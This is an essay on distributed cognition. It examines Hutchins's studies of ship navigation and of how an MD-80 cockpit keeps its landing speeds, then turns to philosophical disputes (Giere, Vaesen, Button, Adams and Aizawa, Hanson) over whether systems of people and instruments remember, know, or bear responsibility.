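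An invented example shows how this could happen. At first, the recorder adds the compass heading to each relative bearing and passes the result to the plotter, who adds the deviation and then the variation. This takes nine additions per fix. During a pause, the plotter notices that he will need the same two corrections again, so he adds them in advance, 2 plus 14, and keeps the total of 16 ready. The fix now takes seven additions.

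On the next round, the recorder gets the compass heading before the bearings come in. While he waits, he asks the plotter for the 16 and adds it to the heading. Each bearing then needs only one more addition, so the fix takes five additions in total. The plotter wanted to avoid repeating a sum, and the recorder wanted to use a spare moment. Neither compared the possible procedures, but together they arrived at one of the three groupings that need the fewest additions.

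Such an arrangement lasts only if each person also comes to expect the other's contribution. Once the recorder gives the plotter bearings that are already corrected, the plotter stops correcting them himself. If he forgot and added the 16 again, the lines would be badly wrong and the two men would have to talk about who was doing what. Errors and delays can therefore help establish a division of labour that nobody has spelled out.

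This kind of improvisation happens within a framework that people did design. The formula was standard, and a warship carries a magnetic compass so that its crew can navigate without a gyrocompass. *Batten the Hatches* (2026), a study of how military mariners respond to cyber incidents, describes similar preparation today. Nautical doctrine assumes that no single navigation system is fully reliable, and the mariners in the study treated manual navigation as an expected fallback. Ten of the 16 also sought to bring in more people, such as engineers, the commanding officer or additional members of the navigation team.

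The method for correcting a magnetic compass was already known, but the crew had to find a way to divide the work so they could make the corrections quickly enough to keep up with the ship.

### Whether the organisation found it first

Hutchins concludes that the solution was "clearly discovered by the organization itself" before any participant discovered it, and that the participants may have represented it, and so learned it, once it existed. He judges it to be the sort of solution one would hope for from a designer. Working out the ship's true heading once for each fix would deserve that praise.

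How far the conclusion holds depends on what "discovered" means. In one sense, a group discovers a better procedure when it starts using it and keeps doing so. A path across a lawn forms this way, as each walker takes the easiest route and flattens the grass a little for the next. In a stronger sense, discovering a procedure means recognising that it is better and why. The *Palau*'s team may well have settled into a better procedure before any member recognised it as better. But the description of individuals adapting to local demands does not show that the organisation, as distinct from its members, recognised anything.

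Any one sailor may not have had the idea for how the team came to work. To explain how it developed, a researcher would have to follow the exchange of numbers between the recorder and the plotter, since each man's adjustments changed the other's task. The team is the better unit of analysis for this purpose, even though individuals carried out every step.

The claim also requires that no member understood the arrangement before it became stable, which is harder to establish because understanding comes in degrees. A recorder might be able to do only his own part, or he might be able to describe the whole sequence to a sailor relieving him. He would understand it better still if he could explain that the three bearings share one heading, so the team must read the compass again in a turn.

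Recordings can provide evidence about whether any member of the team saw the whole solution early on. If one had, he would probably have given instructions, and the others would have changed their methods at about the same time. A series of partial changes, each prompted by a delay or a missing number, would support Hutchins. But a busy plotter might start using a better method without saying so, so the absence of an announcement is weak evidence that nobody had thought of it. "Clearly" therefore seems too strong for a claim about what the participants had not yet realised.

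Speech is also only part of the record. *Robust Embodied Navigation* describes a later project in which Hutchins digitised his video records of ship navigation and studied how the team adapts to disturbances. His main hypothesis was that the team's robustness depends partly on how navigators use their bodies in their work. If that is right, a sailor might show a grasp of the procedure by pointing to a number or reaching for a tool before he could put it into words. If this counts as understanding, a participant may have found the solution before he described it.

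The ignorance Hutchins attributes to the participants was temporary and limited to how they had come to share a calculation. The calculation itself was ordinary navigation. The plotter could have checked the whole arrangement by correcting one bearing from the beginning, and he could have learned the new routine by watching it for a few minutes. A procedure that develops among AI agents may be much harder to check in this way.

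### If the ship had run aground

If the recorder and the plotter in the invented sequence had each assumed that the other was adding the deviation, the improvised routine would have made every true bearing 2 degrees too low.

On the example chart used earlier, with the ship at (2, −2), the bearings would be 313, 043 and 358 instead of 315, 045 and 000. The three lines would enclose a triangle whose corners all lie east of the ship, about 260 to 330 metres away. Its longest side would be only about 130 metres, so it might look like a reasonably good fix. If the church tower stood a mile further south, at (2, 2), the lines would meet at a single point, also in the wrong place.

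The usual check fails here because the same error affects all three bearings. Working out the true heading once carries a similar risk. If each addition has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, about 17 per cent of fixes contain at least one error with nine separate additions, compared with about 10 per cent with five. However, two of those five additions produce the shared heading. In about 4 per cent of fixes, an error in those two would shift all the bearings together, and the triangle would reveal this less clearly than it reveals a single bad bearing.

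If the missing deviation had put the *Palau* aground, there would be no reason to blame the bearing takers, who reported the angles they saw and had no part in correcting them. It would be more plausible to blame the recorder and the plotter, since a competent navigator knows that a magnetic compass has deviation. In an established procedure, the person whose job is to add it can be at fault for forgetting, but here nobody had assigned that job. Each man could have asked whether the other was doing it. How much blame he deserves for not asking depends on how much time he had and whether anything made him doubt the result.

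The navigator and the assistant had more reason to ask, since as supervisors they had to make sure that somebody did every step. They also knew enough to see what was missing. Navy regulations had long required the navigator to keep record books of all observations and computations used to navigate the ship, so a missing correction might have been visible on paper. But the navigator was also supervising the junior officer at the conn during an emergency. Blaming the navigator for not checking the sums would be fair only if the navigator had a real opportunity to check them.

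In the ship's ordinary routine, the navigator seems to have met the tracing condition even on the single-person reading. To meet it after the breakdown, the navigator needed only to be "in the position to understand" the new division of labour, not to have designed it or even noticed it. But that would have required a minute or two to look at the log and ask who was adding what, and the navigator might not have had that time in a narrow channel without power.

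Sailors can also be to blame for failing to pass on what they know. *What Went Wrong*, a briefing slide about an unnamed incident, lists three separate helmsmen and their supervising officers who noticed problems with a gyrocompass repeater, the dial that displays the compass's reading, but failed to tell their reliefs how significant the history of the problem was. One of the supervising officers reported it to a junior officer, but the report never reached the captain or the officer directing the ship. As on the *Palau*, the knowledge was spread over several people, but each of them knew something worth passing on. A recorder on the *Palau* who had no idea that the deviation was missing would have had nothing to report.

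Some of the blame might lie with people who were not on the bridge. Engineers could have neglected the plant, or commanders could have failed to train the team for the loss of its gyrocompass. Several mariners in *Batten the Hatches* thought reliance on electronic navigation had weakened the traditional skills their backups depend on. If a navy knows this and does nothing, it is easier to blame for a failed improvisation than its sailors are.

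If the *Palau* had run aground, its captain would probably have lost his post whatever an inquiry found about the arithmetic. The Navy soon relieved the captain of the cruiser *Port Royal* after it ran onto a charted reef near Honolulu's airport. StrategyPage's *Leadership* (2009) calls this normal after such a grounding and attributes the accident to mistakes by key members of the crew. Removing a captain in this way holds him responsible because of his office.

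Deciding who deserves blame can take far longer. After a squadron of American destroyers ran onto the California coast in 1923, the Navy court-martialled 11 officers. According to The Atavist Magazine's *Dead Reckoning*, people are still arguing a century later about who was at fault.

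## Remembering landing speeds in an MD-80 cockpit

On the *Palau*, the plotter used each bearing soon after hearing it. But an airline crew works out its landing speeds about half an hour before touchdown, then needs the right one at several points in the descent while also flying the aeroplane and talking to controllers. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), Hutchins studied how crews manage this in the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized airliner.

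Hutchins was a qualified commercial pilot and had observed more than 100 airline flights from the cockpit over six years. He wrote a stylised account of a single approach, based on a major airline's manual and on what he had seen, because he thought the technical detail of describing each flight would overwhelm readers who don't fly. He never saw a crew fail to calculate and set the speeds. However, he doesn't report how often crews set them wrongly or caught a mistake, so the paper explains how the procedure works but doesn't measure how reliable it is.

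### Why the safe speed changes

An airliner's wings are shaped for fast flight and produce too little lift at low speed, so before landing the crew extends slats from the front edge and flaps from the rear edge to make the wing larger and change its shape. Each slat and flap setting has a speed below which the wing stalls, meaning it abruptly stops producing enough lift and the aeroplane loses height. The minimum manoeuvring speed for a setting is a safe margin above that stall speed.

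The landing itself has a target speed, called the reference speed or Vref. Landing too fast uses more runway and would make a crash worse, but an aeroplane that is too slow is hard to control and may be unable to climb away if the crew has to abandon the landing.

All these speeds depend on weight. Lift increases with the square of the airspeed, so the speed a wing needs increases with the square root of the weight it has to carry:

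new speed = old speed × √(new weight ÷ old weight)

If Vref is 128 knots at 122,000 pounds, it is about 123 knots at 112,000 pounds. A 2,000-pound difference changes Vref by only about one knot.

Extending the flaps early as a precaution would put a heavy load on them, because the plane is still flying fast. According to one manual that Hutchins quotes, pilots should extend them near the minimum speed for the current setting. The crew therefore has to extend the flaps in several steps, each within a fairly narrow range of speeds.

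### From the weight display to the flaps

One pilot, the pilot flying, controls the aeroplane. The other, the pilot not flying, handles the radio, the checklists and the aircraft's systems. While the workload is still light, the pilot not flying reads the aeroplane's weight, 121,600 pounds in Hutchins's example, from a display on the centre panel. A booklet has a card for each weight, usually in steps of 2,000 pounds, so this pilot opens it at the card for 122,000 pounds and props it up where both pilots can see it.

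The pilot not flying then reads out the speeds, and the pilot flying repeats them. Each pilot slides four markers, called speed bugs, along the rim of their own airspeed dial. The first goes at 227 knots, the minimum speed with the slats and flaps retracted. The second goes at 177 knots, the minimum with only the slats extended, and the third at 152 knots, the minimum with the slats extended and the flaps at 15 degrees. The last goes at 128 knots, Vref with the flaps at 40 degrees.

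Ten to fifteen minutes later, the aeroplane begins to slow and the needle moves back round the dial. As the needle nears the marker at 227, the pilot flying calls for the slats. The other pilot checks that the speed is right for the slats and moves a handle to the label that matches the call. The aeroplane can now safely slow to 177 knots, and when the needle nears that marker, the pilot flying calls for the first flaps. The markers divide the dial into regions, and pilots learn to see each region as belonging to a wing setting, so they don't need to read the numbers again.

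The same speeds exist in several forms during the approach, and these forms last for very different lengths of time:

| Representation | What it stands for | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Printed booklet | The right speeds for every weight | The working life of the aeroplane |
| Weight display | The aeroplane's present weight | Changes continuously as the engines burn fuel |
| Booklet open at one card | The weight and speeds the crew has chosen | Until someone turns the page |
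| Spoken numbers | One speed at a time | A moment |
| Markers on the two dials | The speeds for this approach | Until someone moves them |
| Airspeed needle | The present speed | Changes continuously |
| Pilots' own memories | Some or all of the speeds | Unknown |

A fifth marker, which pilots call the salmon bug because of its orange colour, shows the speed the crew has selected for the autopilot system. On the final approach, the pilot not flying must speak up whenever the speed is more than five knots off target. The pilot can check this without subtracting, because the base of the salmon bug covers about ten knots of the scale, five on each side of the target. If the needle points at any part of the base, the speed is close enough.

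The designers apparently never planned this use. The engineer who wrote the specifications for the equivalent dial on the Boeing 757 and 767 told Hutchins that the specifications didn't state the width of the marker's base. In the drawings, the base just fits between the large ticks on the scale, so the marker is easy to find but never hides more than one of them. The pilots used a width chosen for legibility to measure speeds. Hutchins's evidence about the designers comes from aircraft other than the MD-80, but the method works on any dial with a marker of that width.

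### Checks that share a source

During the final approach checklist, each pilot compares the markers on their own dial with those on the other dial and with the card. Which mistakes this can reveal depends on where the mistake entered:

| Mistake | Do the dials match each other? | Do both dials match the card? | Does the card match the weight display? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pilot sets a marker wrongly | No | No | Yes |
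| One pilot misreads the card aloud and both set the wrong speed | Yes | No | Yes |
| A pilot chooses the wrong card | Yes | Yes | No |
| The weight display is wrong | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose the pilot not flying opens the booklet at 112,000 pounds instead of 122,000. Both pilots then set their landing speed markers at about 123 knots instead of 128. Their settings match when they run the checklist, and at 500 feet the pilot not flying may report that the speed is on target. If the correct speed was 1.3 times the stall speed, a usual standard for airliners of that period, the crew's margin above the stall has shrunk from 30 per cent to about 25 per cent, though they may well land safely without ever learning of the error.

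Only the weight display can expose this mistake directly. Hutchins points out that the card normally sits a few inches below the display, so pilots can compare the two at a glance. But he describes this as a check they can easily make if they have time or feel that something is wrong, whereas the checklist requires them to compare the dials with the card.

Pilots also remember roughly what speeds to expect for an aeroplane of a certain weight. This would probably stop a crew from accepting a landing speed of 90 knots. It is less likely to stop them from accepting a mistaken speed of 123 knots, because an error of that size is within the normal variation between flights.

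In *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow*, a report to NASA completed in 1999, Hutchins states the general principle that detecting an error requires comparing representations of the same thing from different sources or processes. His example is an airline that wanted to stop crews from flying at the wrong altitude. Under its new procedure, one pilot sets the altitude in a window on the panel, announces it, and points at the window until the other pilot has read the altitude aloud. Hutchins counts eight opportunities to detect an error under this procedure, up from four.

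By Hutchins's own principle, though, the eight are not equally useful. If the first pilot misheard the controller and the second wasn't listening, the second will correctly read out the wrong altitude. Hutchins also recommends that both pilots listen to the controller, because this adds another source.

Computers have not removed the problem. Slides from NASA describe a take-off procedure in which the crew types in the weight of the loaded aircraft without fuel. The flight computer calculates the total weight from that figure, and the crew uses the total to calculate the take-off speeds, flap setting and thrust. If the crew mistypes the first weight, all the later figures can be wrong but still consistent with one another.

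The slides also discuss a crew whose aircraft struck its tail on the runway after someone entered the wrong take-off weight. The pilots entered a weight in a separate device to calculate the speeds, and the flight computer made its own rougher calculation from another weight entry. A large difference between the two results could have revealed the error, but only if someone noticed it and took it seriously.

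According to SKYbrary's *FMS Data Input Errors*, the airlines' trade association found 309 safety reports of wrong entries in flight computers between 2007 and 2011. A fifth of them, or about 60, concerned performance data, and most of the rest concerned navigation. These figures don't give an error rate, because they leave out the number of flights and any mistakes that crews corrected without reporting. The worst accident SKYbrary links to wrong take-off data destroyed a Boeing 747 freighter at Halifax in 2004 and killed everyone aboard.

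### Whose memory it is

A speed marker lets a pilot on final approach check the plane's speed by seeing whether the needle is next to the marker. Without it, the pilot would have to remember the landing speed, find it on the scale and compare it with the needle. Hutchins rejects the usual description of the markers as a memory aid, because they remove the need to remember the number rather than improve the pilot's memory. The speed still has to be kept somewhere until the crew uses it, and Hutchins concludes that the markers are "part of the process by which the cockpit system remembers speeds".

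He defines this kind of memory as a system creating a representation, saving it, and later using it to organise what happens next. The markers meet this definition, and an interruption from a controller doesn't disturb them as it can a pilot's memory. The crew can therefore do the calculation early and use the result when they are busy.

Hutchins goes too far when he says the markers do not help pilots remember. He also says that hearing the speeds, reading them and setting the markers may fix the numbers more firmly in the pilots' minds, and he accepts that the crew probably remembers some of the speeds in the ordinary sense. Pilots must also remember what each marker means, because the dial has no labels for the wing settings. It is fairer to say that the crew may recall the numbers but can fly the approach correctly without doing so.

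Newer cockpits provide some evidence that this analysis explains more than a study of pilots alone. In many of them, a speed tape, which is a moving strip of numbers, has replaced the round dial. Hutchins reports in the 1999 paper that many pilots were uncomfortable with tapes and had trouble explaining why. A theory concerned only with how pilots take in information would predict that the tape works as well as the dial, because it shows the present speed accurately and legibly.

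His explanation is that the dial always showed the aeroplane's full range of speeds, and the needle's position looked different at high and low speeds even from the corner of the eye. A tape looks much the same at any speed, so pilots had to read and interpret a number instead of just seeing the needle's position. This is plausible, though pilots' complaints are not a controlled comparison. Hutchins had already designed a tape that always shows the full range, as part of a new interface for the autopilot. UCSD's *Distributed Cognition in Aviation* records that his team compared a prototype of the interface with the Boeing 747-400's in a NASA simulator.

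*How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, a later article, agrees that studying the whole cockpit was an advance on studying individual pilots, but argues that neither Hutchins's analysis nor a later study of take-off speeds adequately describes how people and equipment work together there.

### Is it really memory?

The sociologist Graham Button objects to the whole vocabulary in *Against 'distributed cognition'* (2008). According to the blog post *as against distributed cognition or* (2016), which quotes the article, Button thinks that cognitive scientists were wrong to give technical meanings to everyday words such as "memory" and "plan", and that applying those meanings to the world outside the head makes the mistake worse.

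Button borrows an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein in which everyone has a box containing something they call a beetle, and nobody can look into anyone else's box. The word "beetle" can still be useful, but its use can't depend on what is in the boxes. Button says people similarly recognise pain in others from how they act and the situation they are in. If the same is true of memory, we say that a pilot remembers a speed because the pilot can state it when asked, or corrects somebody who gets it wrong. A plastic marker does neither, so calling its position a memory goes beyond the word's ordinary use.

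Hutchins could answer that he has openly given the word "memory" a technical meaning, as engineers did when they spoke of computer memory. Blomberg reports a bolder answer from *Cognition in the Wild*, where Hutchins argues that handling symbols step by step literally describes what people do together with charts and instruments, and that psychologists borrowed this description as a metaphor for the mind. If so, applying it to a cockpit returns it to its original use. This argument works better for "computation" than for "memory", because people spoke of one another's memories long before anyone studied the mind scientifically.

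Button also complains that distributed cognition "looks outside of the setting" and turns to the brain to explain how people organise an activity. This describes the MD-80 study poorly, because the study follows cards, dials and spoken numbers in detail and only afterwards treats what happens inside the pilots' heads. Hutchins could have written "keeps" wherever he wrote "remembers" and lost very little of the explanation. But Button's objection does rule out treating the cockpit's memory as evidence that the cockpit knows or understands anything.

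Adams and Aizawa grant that cognition could in principle extend beyond the brain. *The bounds of cognition* (2001) argues only that nobody has shown that it already does. A common form of their objection is that Hutchins and others mistake a cause of cognition for a part of it. In a review discussing their view, the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro gives the example of a shovel, which helps me dig a hole I might not manage without it, though my muscles don't extend into the shovel. Similarly, the marker may cause a pilot to call for flaps at the right moment without being part of anyone's thinking.

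Adams and Aizawa propose in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* that cognitive processes involve "nonderived content", meaning that they represent things without anyone assigning them a meaning. The marker at 128 stands for the landing speed only because pilots use it that way. Adams and Aizawa also appeal to psychological laws, including those about how people form and recall memories. A pilot may mix up several numbers heard in a row, but a marker stays where the pilot put it.

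Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh argued in 2000 that a process is cognitive because of how its elements work together, wherever they are. The philosopher Michael Wheeler supports a similar view with functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does, not what it is made of. On this view, something that stores a speed and supplies it when needed could count as memory, whether it is made of neurons or plastic.

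How well this answers Adams and Aizawa depends on how much detail we include in describing what memory does. If memory is just keeping information for later use, the marker counts as memory, but so does a shopping list. The marker doesn't count if the description also has to cover how people confuse and forget things. Hutchins himself stresses that the marker is much less likely to lose a landing speed than a pilot is to forget it, and this reliability is why it is useful in a cockpit.

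The shovel comparison counts against one passage in the MD-80 study, where Hutchins suggests that a pilot's memory of the speeds may consist of continual interaction with the cards, dials and other representations. It doesn't refute his main claim that the cockpit remembers, much as a person with a shovel digs the hole even though only the person has muscles. Adams and Aizawa could accept that the cockpit as a whole stores and uses the speeds, and still refuse to call this cognition. Blomberg describes a more modest view, from Rupert, that thinking happens inside people but depends heavily on tools around them. That view explains the speed markers equally well, so the MD-80 case gives no reason to choose between the two views. In his 2013 article, Hutchins proposed shifting attention from local examples of extended minds to the wider culture in which people think.

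### Who understands the speeds

The navigator of the *Palau* could in principle have carried out every step of a fix, but the captain of an MD-80 could not produce the speed cards. Engineers and test pilots determined those speeds by measuring when the wing stalls in each setting and adding a margin. The cards let a crew use the speeds without knowing how to work them out.

Pilots still understand a good deal about the speeds. They know that flying too slowly risks a stall, that a heavier aeroplane needs more speed, and that each speed card is right for only one aircraft weight. This lets them choose a card, question one that looks wrong, and explain why the mistake would matter. The engineers know more about how the speeds are derived but may know less about how crews use the instruments, as the ten-knot marker shows.

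US law puts one person in charge despite this division. Section 91.3 of the Federal Aviation Regulations makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and the final authority over it. On an airliner, this is normally the captain, even when the first officer is flying. In an emergency, the pilot in command may break other flight rules as far as necessary, but must then send the authorities a written report if they ask for one, even if breaking the rule was right.

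None of this requires knowing how the speeds were derived. Under the regulations, the pilot in command must become familiar with all available information about each flight before it begins, including runway lengths and the distances needed for take-off and landing. Pilots must also keep within the limits in the approved flight manual. The captain is therefore legally required to know and follow the published figures, while manufacturers and regulators are responsible for establishing that the figures are sound.

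If a first officer chose the wrong card and the aeroplane stalled, the captain would be responsible as the commander of the flight. Whether the captain was also to blame would depend on factors such as whether there was time to compare the card with the weight display. If the card had the right weight but a misprinted speed, that comparison would not reveal the error. The captain would still be responsible, but the blame would more plausibly fall on whoever printed or approved the card, unless the speed was so odd that any competent pilot would have questioned it.

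The captain also seems to satisfy the tracing condition on the single-person reading, since a person can understand what the aeroplane can do without being able to design its wing. But the captain still has to know when the published speeds no longer apply. Ice on the wings, for example, can make them stall at a higher speed than the card allows for. A pilot who knows this can add speed or ask for advice without knowing the original calculations. Using a number without knowing where it came from becomes more dangerous when the crew faces a failure that neither the card nor their training covers and has no time to ask an engineer.

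## The Hubble Space Telescope and the dispute over whether such systems know

The philosopher of science Ronald Giere applied Hutchins's approach to observatories and physics laboratories. On the *Palau*, the plotter and the navigator knew the ship's position because they could read it off the chart. It is harder to say who or what knows a result that hundreds of people and machines have produced together.

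Giere (2006) describes the Hubble Space Telescope as an exemplary distributed cognitive system. In *Giere's (in)appropriation of distributed cognition*, his critic Krist Vaesen writes that making one of its pictures takes electronic detectors, computers in orbit and on the ground, relay satellites, and a team to run it all. Each step slightly alters the signal. No one person could produce such a picture, and neither could any number of people without the equipment.

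In *Computation and Agency in Scientific Cognition* (2003), Giere calls the system a hybrid of physical, computational and human parts. Hutchins treated all the work of fixing a ship's position as computation, but Giere doubts that the telescope itself computes anything. He explains this kind of doubt in *The Role of Computation in Scientific Cognition* with the example of a ball dropped from height h. Its height after t seconds is roughly h − ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity. People can calculate the height from this formula, but the ball falls without calculating anything, because it contains no symbols or rules for transforming them. By the same reasoning, a mirror that focuses starlight isn't calculating where the light should go. The claim that the whole system computes is therefore harder to defend for the telescope than for the *Palau*'s team.

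### What the system does and what people know

In the mid-1980s, Giere spent a long time watching the work at a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, at Indiana University. He sometimes took great pains to photograph an instrument without people or other equipment in the picture. In *Scientific Cognition as Distributed Cognition*, he calls this approach completely mistaken, because understanding such a laboratory requires seeing how its people and machines interact. He also thinks it is a mistake to ask who gathers the data, since the accelerator, detectors, computers and people gather it together.

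Long multiplication is a simpler example. Few people can multiply 456 by 789 in their heads. With a pencil, they only need to remember the products of single digits, write down the partial results (4,104, then 36,480, then 319,200) and add them to get 359,784. Giere considers the person and the written figures together to be the system that multiplies.

If the paper is part of the system, it is not obvious where the system ends. The cyclotron ran on electricity from a coal-fired power station, so Giere asks whether the system extends to the coal mines of Montana. He answers that the electricity lets the machine produce a result but doesn't affect which result it produces. The operator who keeps the beam steady affects the quality of the result. If the laboratory had sent its data to a computer in Montana for processing, that computer would have been part of the system.

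Giere is inclined to include in the system anything that affects the quality of the result, even if nobody designed it to do so or knows about it. This seems too generous, since a speck of dust that blurs an image would then be part of the system that makes the discovery. His more cautious rule includes things that people designed to contribute and that work as designed. But under that rule alone, an instrument would stop being part of the system as soon as it broke.

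Giere disagrees with Hutchins about whether words such as "know", "believe" and "remember" apply to whole systems. He imagines a person using a desktop computer to multiply ten-digit numbers much faster than they could alone. He calls the person and computer together a cognitive system, but thinks it would defy common sense to say that this system remembers the answer, forgets it or regrets forgetting it. In his view, only the person can do those things. He concludes that a system can be cognitive without knowing or believing anything, and that only its human members have agency, meaning the capacity to act on intentions.

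The example is more convincing about regret than about memory. People readily say that a computer remembers a password, and Hutchins said that a cockpit remembers its speeds. But Giere doesn't rely only on how people talk. In *The Problem of Agency in Scientific Distributed Cognitive Systems* (2004), he says that whether to extend ideas such as knowledge and mind to whole systems depends on which theory would best help us study science and technology, and is not a straightforward factual question. He sees no need for the extension.

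### Experiments as knowers

The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina extended the idea of a knower beyond the individual. In *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), which Giere quotes at length, she compares molecular biology with high-energy physics at CERN, the laboratory on the French-Swiss border. She argues that in molecular biology the individual scientist is still the knower. But the physics experiments lasted years and involved hundreds of people, and no individual or small group could have produced the results, so she concludes that the experiment itself had replaced the individual as the knower. She even writes that the stories and reports passing between an experiment's members give it "a sort of consciousness".

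Giere agrees that no single physicist can take credit for such a result. His own example is ATLAS, a CERN detector that is 44 metres wide and 22 metres high and weighs 7,000 tons. Specialists in the hardware, the imaging software and theory reach an accepted interpretation only by working together.

But Giere denies that the experiment must therefore know the result. Scientists can say "this experiment has shown that the particle exists" without naming a knower, and individual people can then learn the result in the ordinary way. Giere adds that a claim doesn't count as scientific knowledge until it is public. The system that produces such knowledge therefore includes journals and the wider scientific community.

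Giere has the stronger argument. An orchestra can play a symphony that none of its members could play alone, but only the players and the audience hear it. Similarly, a large experiment can produce a result that no smaller group could, without the experiment itself knowing that result. But Giere's impersonal wording also has a drawback. If the result turns out to be false, "the experiment has shown" doesn't identify who should have checked the detector.

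Philosophers still disagree about such collaborations. *Pritchard's reply to commentaries on 'Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge'* distinguishes the knowledge of an individual who depends heavily on colleagues from knowledge that belongs to the group itself. Pritchard welcomes Mirko Farina's suggestion, based on software engineering, that close collaboration often produces only the individual kind.

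### Vaesen's objection

Vaesen argues that Giere can't reserve knowledge for people and still have a distributed view. Vaesen reads Hutchins as attributing knowledge literally to the crew and its equipment as a whole. If we deny this, he says, we return to the individual view Giere wanted to replace, in which instruments supply evidence and people turn it into knowledge.

His argument starts from the way engineers divide a system into parts. No part of a watch keeps time by itself, but the parts do other jobs that together keep time. If one part did the whole job alone, Vaesen says, the others would no longer be parts of that system. He then assumes that the telescope system's overall job is to produce knowledge, and divides it into four steps:

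capture the data → send it to Earth → put it into a form people can use → turn it into knowledge

On Giere's view, only a human being can do the last step, because data become scientific knowledge only when somebody interprets them and has grounds to think them reliable. But Vaesen argues that this step is the same job that he assigned to the whole system. The first three steps are therefore unnecessary to that job and belong to a separate system:

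- *The telescope*: capture the data → send it to Earth → put it into a form people can use
- *The scientist*: turn the data into knowledge

Vaesen finds this picture natural because each system could do its own job without the other. Even if the equipment did all the calculations and wrote a brilliant report on the age of the universe, nobody would know anything new until a scientist endorsed the report. We would explain that endorsement by looking at the scientist's reasons and judgement.

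Vaesen rejects the possible reply that people and instruments produce the knowledge together, although only people have it. On Giere's own account, Vaesen argues, human judgement turns correct data into knowledge, so the human also produces it. The fact that astronomers could not manage without the telescope doesn't help Giere either. We could not see much without the sun, but cognitive scientists don't normally count it as part of the system they study.

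Vaesen needs to show only that his picture of two systems explains as much as Giere's picture of one. If it does, he thinks philosophers should keep this individual view, because it is the established one, until someone shows that the distributed view explains more. The individual view also avoids the awkward question of whether sending data through space is a cognitive process. Those who dislike this conclusion could accept that instruments produce scientific knowledge, or redefine scientific knowledge to include mere data.

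### How much of the objection survives

Giere replied in *Distributed Cognition as Human Centered although not Human Bound* (2011). He takes Vaesen's argument to depend on a parity principle, from which Vaesen infers that a distributed cognitive system must have cognitive states such as knowledge. Giere says that Vaesen has misinterpreted the principle, which Giere rejects in any case. He holds that scientific cognition centres on human beings but extends beyond them.

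He is right that a system can be cognitive without having knowledge. Under the philosopher Andy Clark's version of the principle, a process outside the head can be cognitive only if we would call it cognitive inside the head. It doesn't follow that a sheet of paper with a long multiplication on it believes the answer.

However, rejecting the parity principle doesn't answer the argument about the four steps, because that argument relies on Giere's own claim that only people know things. A better answer is that the last step is only part of the job. The system starts with light from a galaxy and ends with knowledge about it, while the scientist starts with a finished image. Similarly, workers at the end of a car factory's line do only part of the factory's job, even though the parts don't become a car until they reach them.

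This answer refutes Vaesen's claim that the earlier steps are unnecessary, but it doesn't show that we must count the telescope and the scientist as one system. If a software error leads astronomers to announce a false discovery, we can explain the mistake equally well whether we treat the two as one system or as separate. Giere's view would have an advantage if information regularly flowed both ways, for example if astronomers used each image to decide where to point the telescope next and how to correct its software. Finding out whether this happens would require a close study of their work.

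Vaesen asks for detailed fieldwork of this kind, and Giere's reply doesn't remove the need for it. Lisa Osbeck and Nancy Nersessian have used the distributed approach to study biomedical engineering laboratories. Vaesen accepts that their work shows the approach can be applied to science, but not that the approach explains more than earlier methods.

Vaesen's weakest claim is that a single scientist's abilities can fully explain how data become knowledge. This doesn't fit ATLAS, where no one person can judge the hardware, the software and the theory. He concedes in a footnote that the knower might be a group of scientists, but says the instruments would still be a separate system that supplies them with data. With that concession, he and Giere agree that the knowers are people and disagree mainly about where the system ends.

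Magnus and McClamrock (2014), in *Friends with benefits!*, propose a test that would help Giere. An activity counts as distributed cognition if its task would count as cognitive when one person did it alone, and if the process that carries it out extends beyond that person. They offer this as a sufficient condition, so activities that fail the test might still count. They deliberately leave open whether a scientific team has a mind of its own. The telescope would easily pass the test, but passing would not show who knows the results. Adding up prices with a cash register also passes, so calling the telescope a distributed cognitive system gives very little information about it.

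Rhee (2017), in *Can Scientific Cognition Be Distributed?*, agrees that Giere's reply to Vaesen fails, but criticises him from the opposite direction, for defending a traditional idea of the mind.

Whichever view is right, astronomers depend on one another much as pilots depend on the engineers who calculated their landing speeds. Giere says scientists who claim to know a result must know the system is reliable. No astronomer can personally check every detector and every line of software, so they rely on colleagues to check the rest. This resembles the tracing condition, under which a person can be "in the position to understand" a system by asking others about it.

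### Whether responsibility spreads with action

Giere says that whether a large system knows things is partly a choice of theory. If he is right, it would be strange for anyone's guilt to depend on that choice. But the anthropologist F. Allan Hanson thinks that describing people and things as acting together changes who is responsible.

Hanson (2009), in *Beyond the Skin Bag*, starts from the premise that moral responsibility for an act lies with the subject that carried it out. He holds that if an act requires both people and things, the subject consists of all of them, so responsibility belongs to the whole combination, which he calls an extended agency.

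In Hanson's main example, two people commit a murder. One provokes the victim into chasing him into the street, and the other runs the victim down with a car. Hanson says that the responsible party consists of the two people and the car, though he doesn't claim that the car is responsible by itself. He accepts that moral responsibility requires awareness of the consequences and freedom to choose, and that only the people have these. But he says it also requires having done the deed, and nobody could have done this one without the car.

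The premise that everything an act requires is part of its subject leads to absurd results. The murder also required a victim, so on Hanson's reasoning the victim would share responsibility for it. Hanson allows us to disregard factors that are trivial or constant, such as the make of the car or the force of gravity, but the victim is neither. In *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough*, Giere (2008) objected to an earlier version of the argument on the grounds that an object isn't morally responsible just because it was causally necessary.

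Hanson anticipates the objection that the car is only causally responsible, as a high wind is for blowing down a tree. He replies that we can't always separate what people do from what machines do. His example is Eurotransplant, a computerised system that ranks patients waiting for donor organs. If such a system included machine learning, he argues, it would eventually become impossible to tell which part did what, and we would have to hold the whole responsible. But if we can't tell who did something, we don't know who is responsible, and that is no reason to hold the equipment responsible too, just as police who can't establish which of two suspects fired a gun have no reason to conclude that the gun is partly to blame.

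Hanson also compares a woman's responsibility when she rides a bicycle, when she drives a car and later when, as president, she can order a nuclear attack. She is the same person in each case, so he thinks that only her membership of different extended agencies can explain why her responsibility grows. A simpler explanation is that she knows she can do more harm in each successive case.

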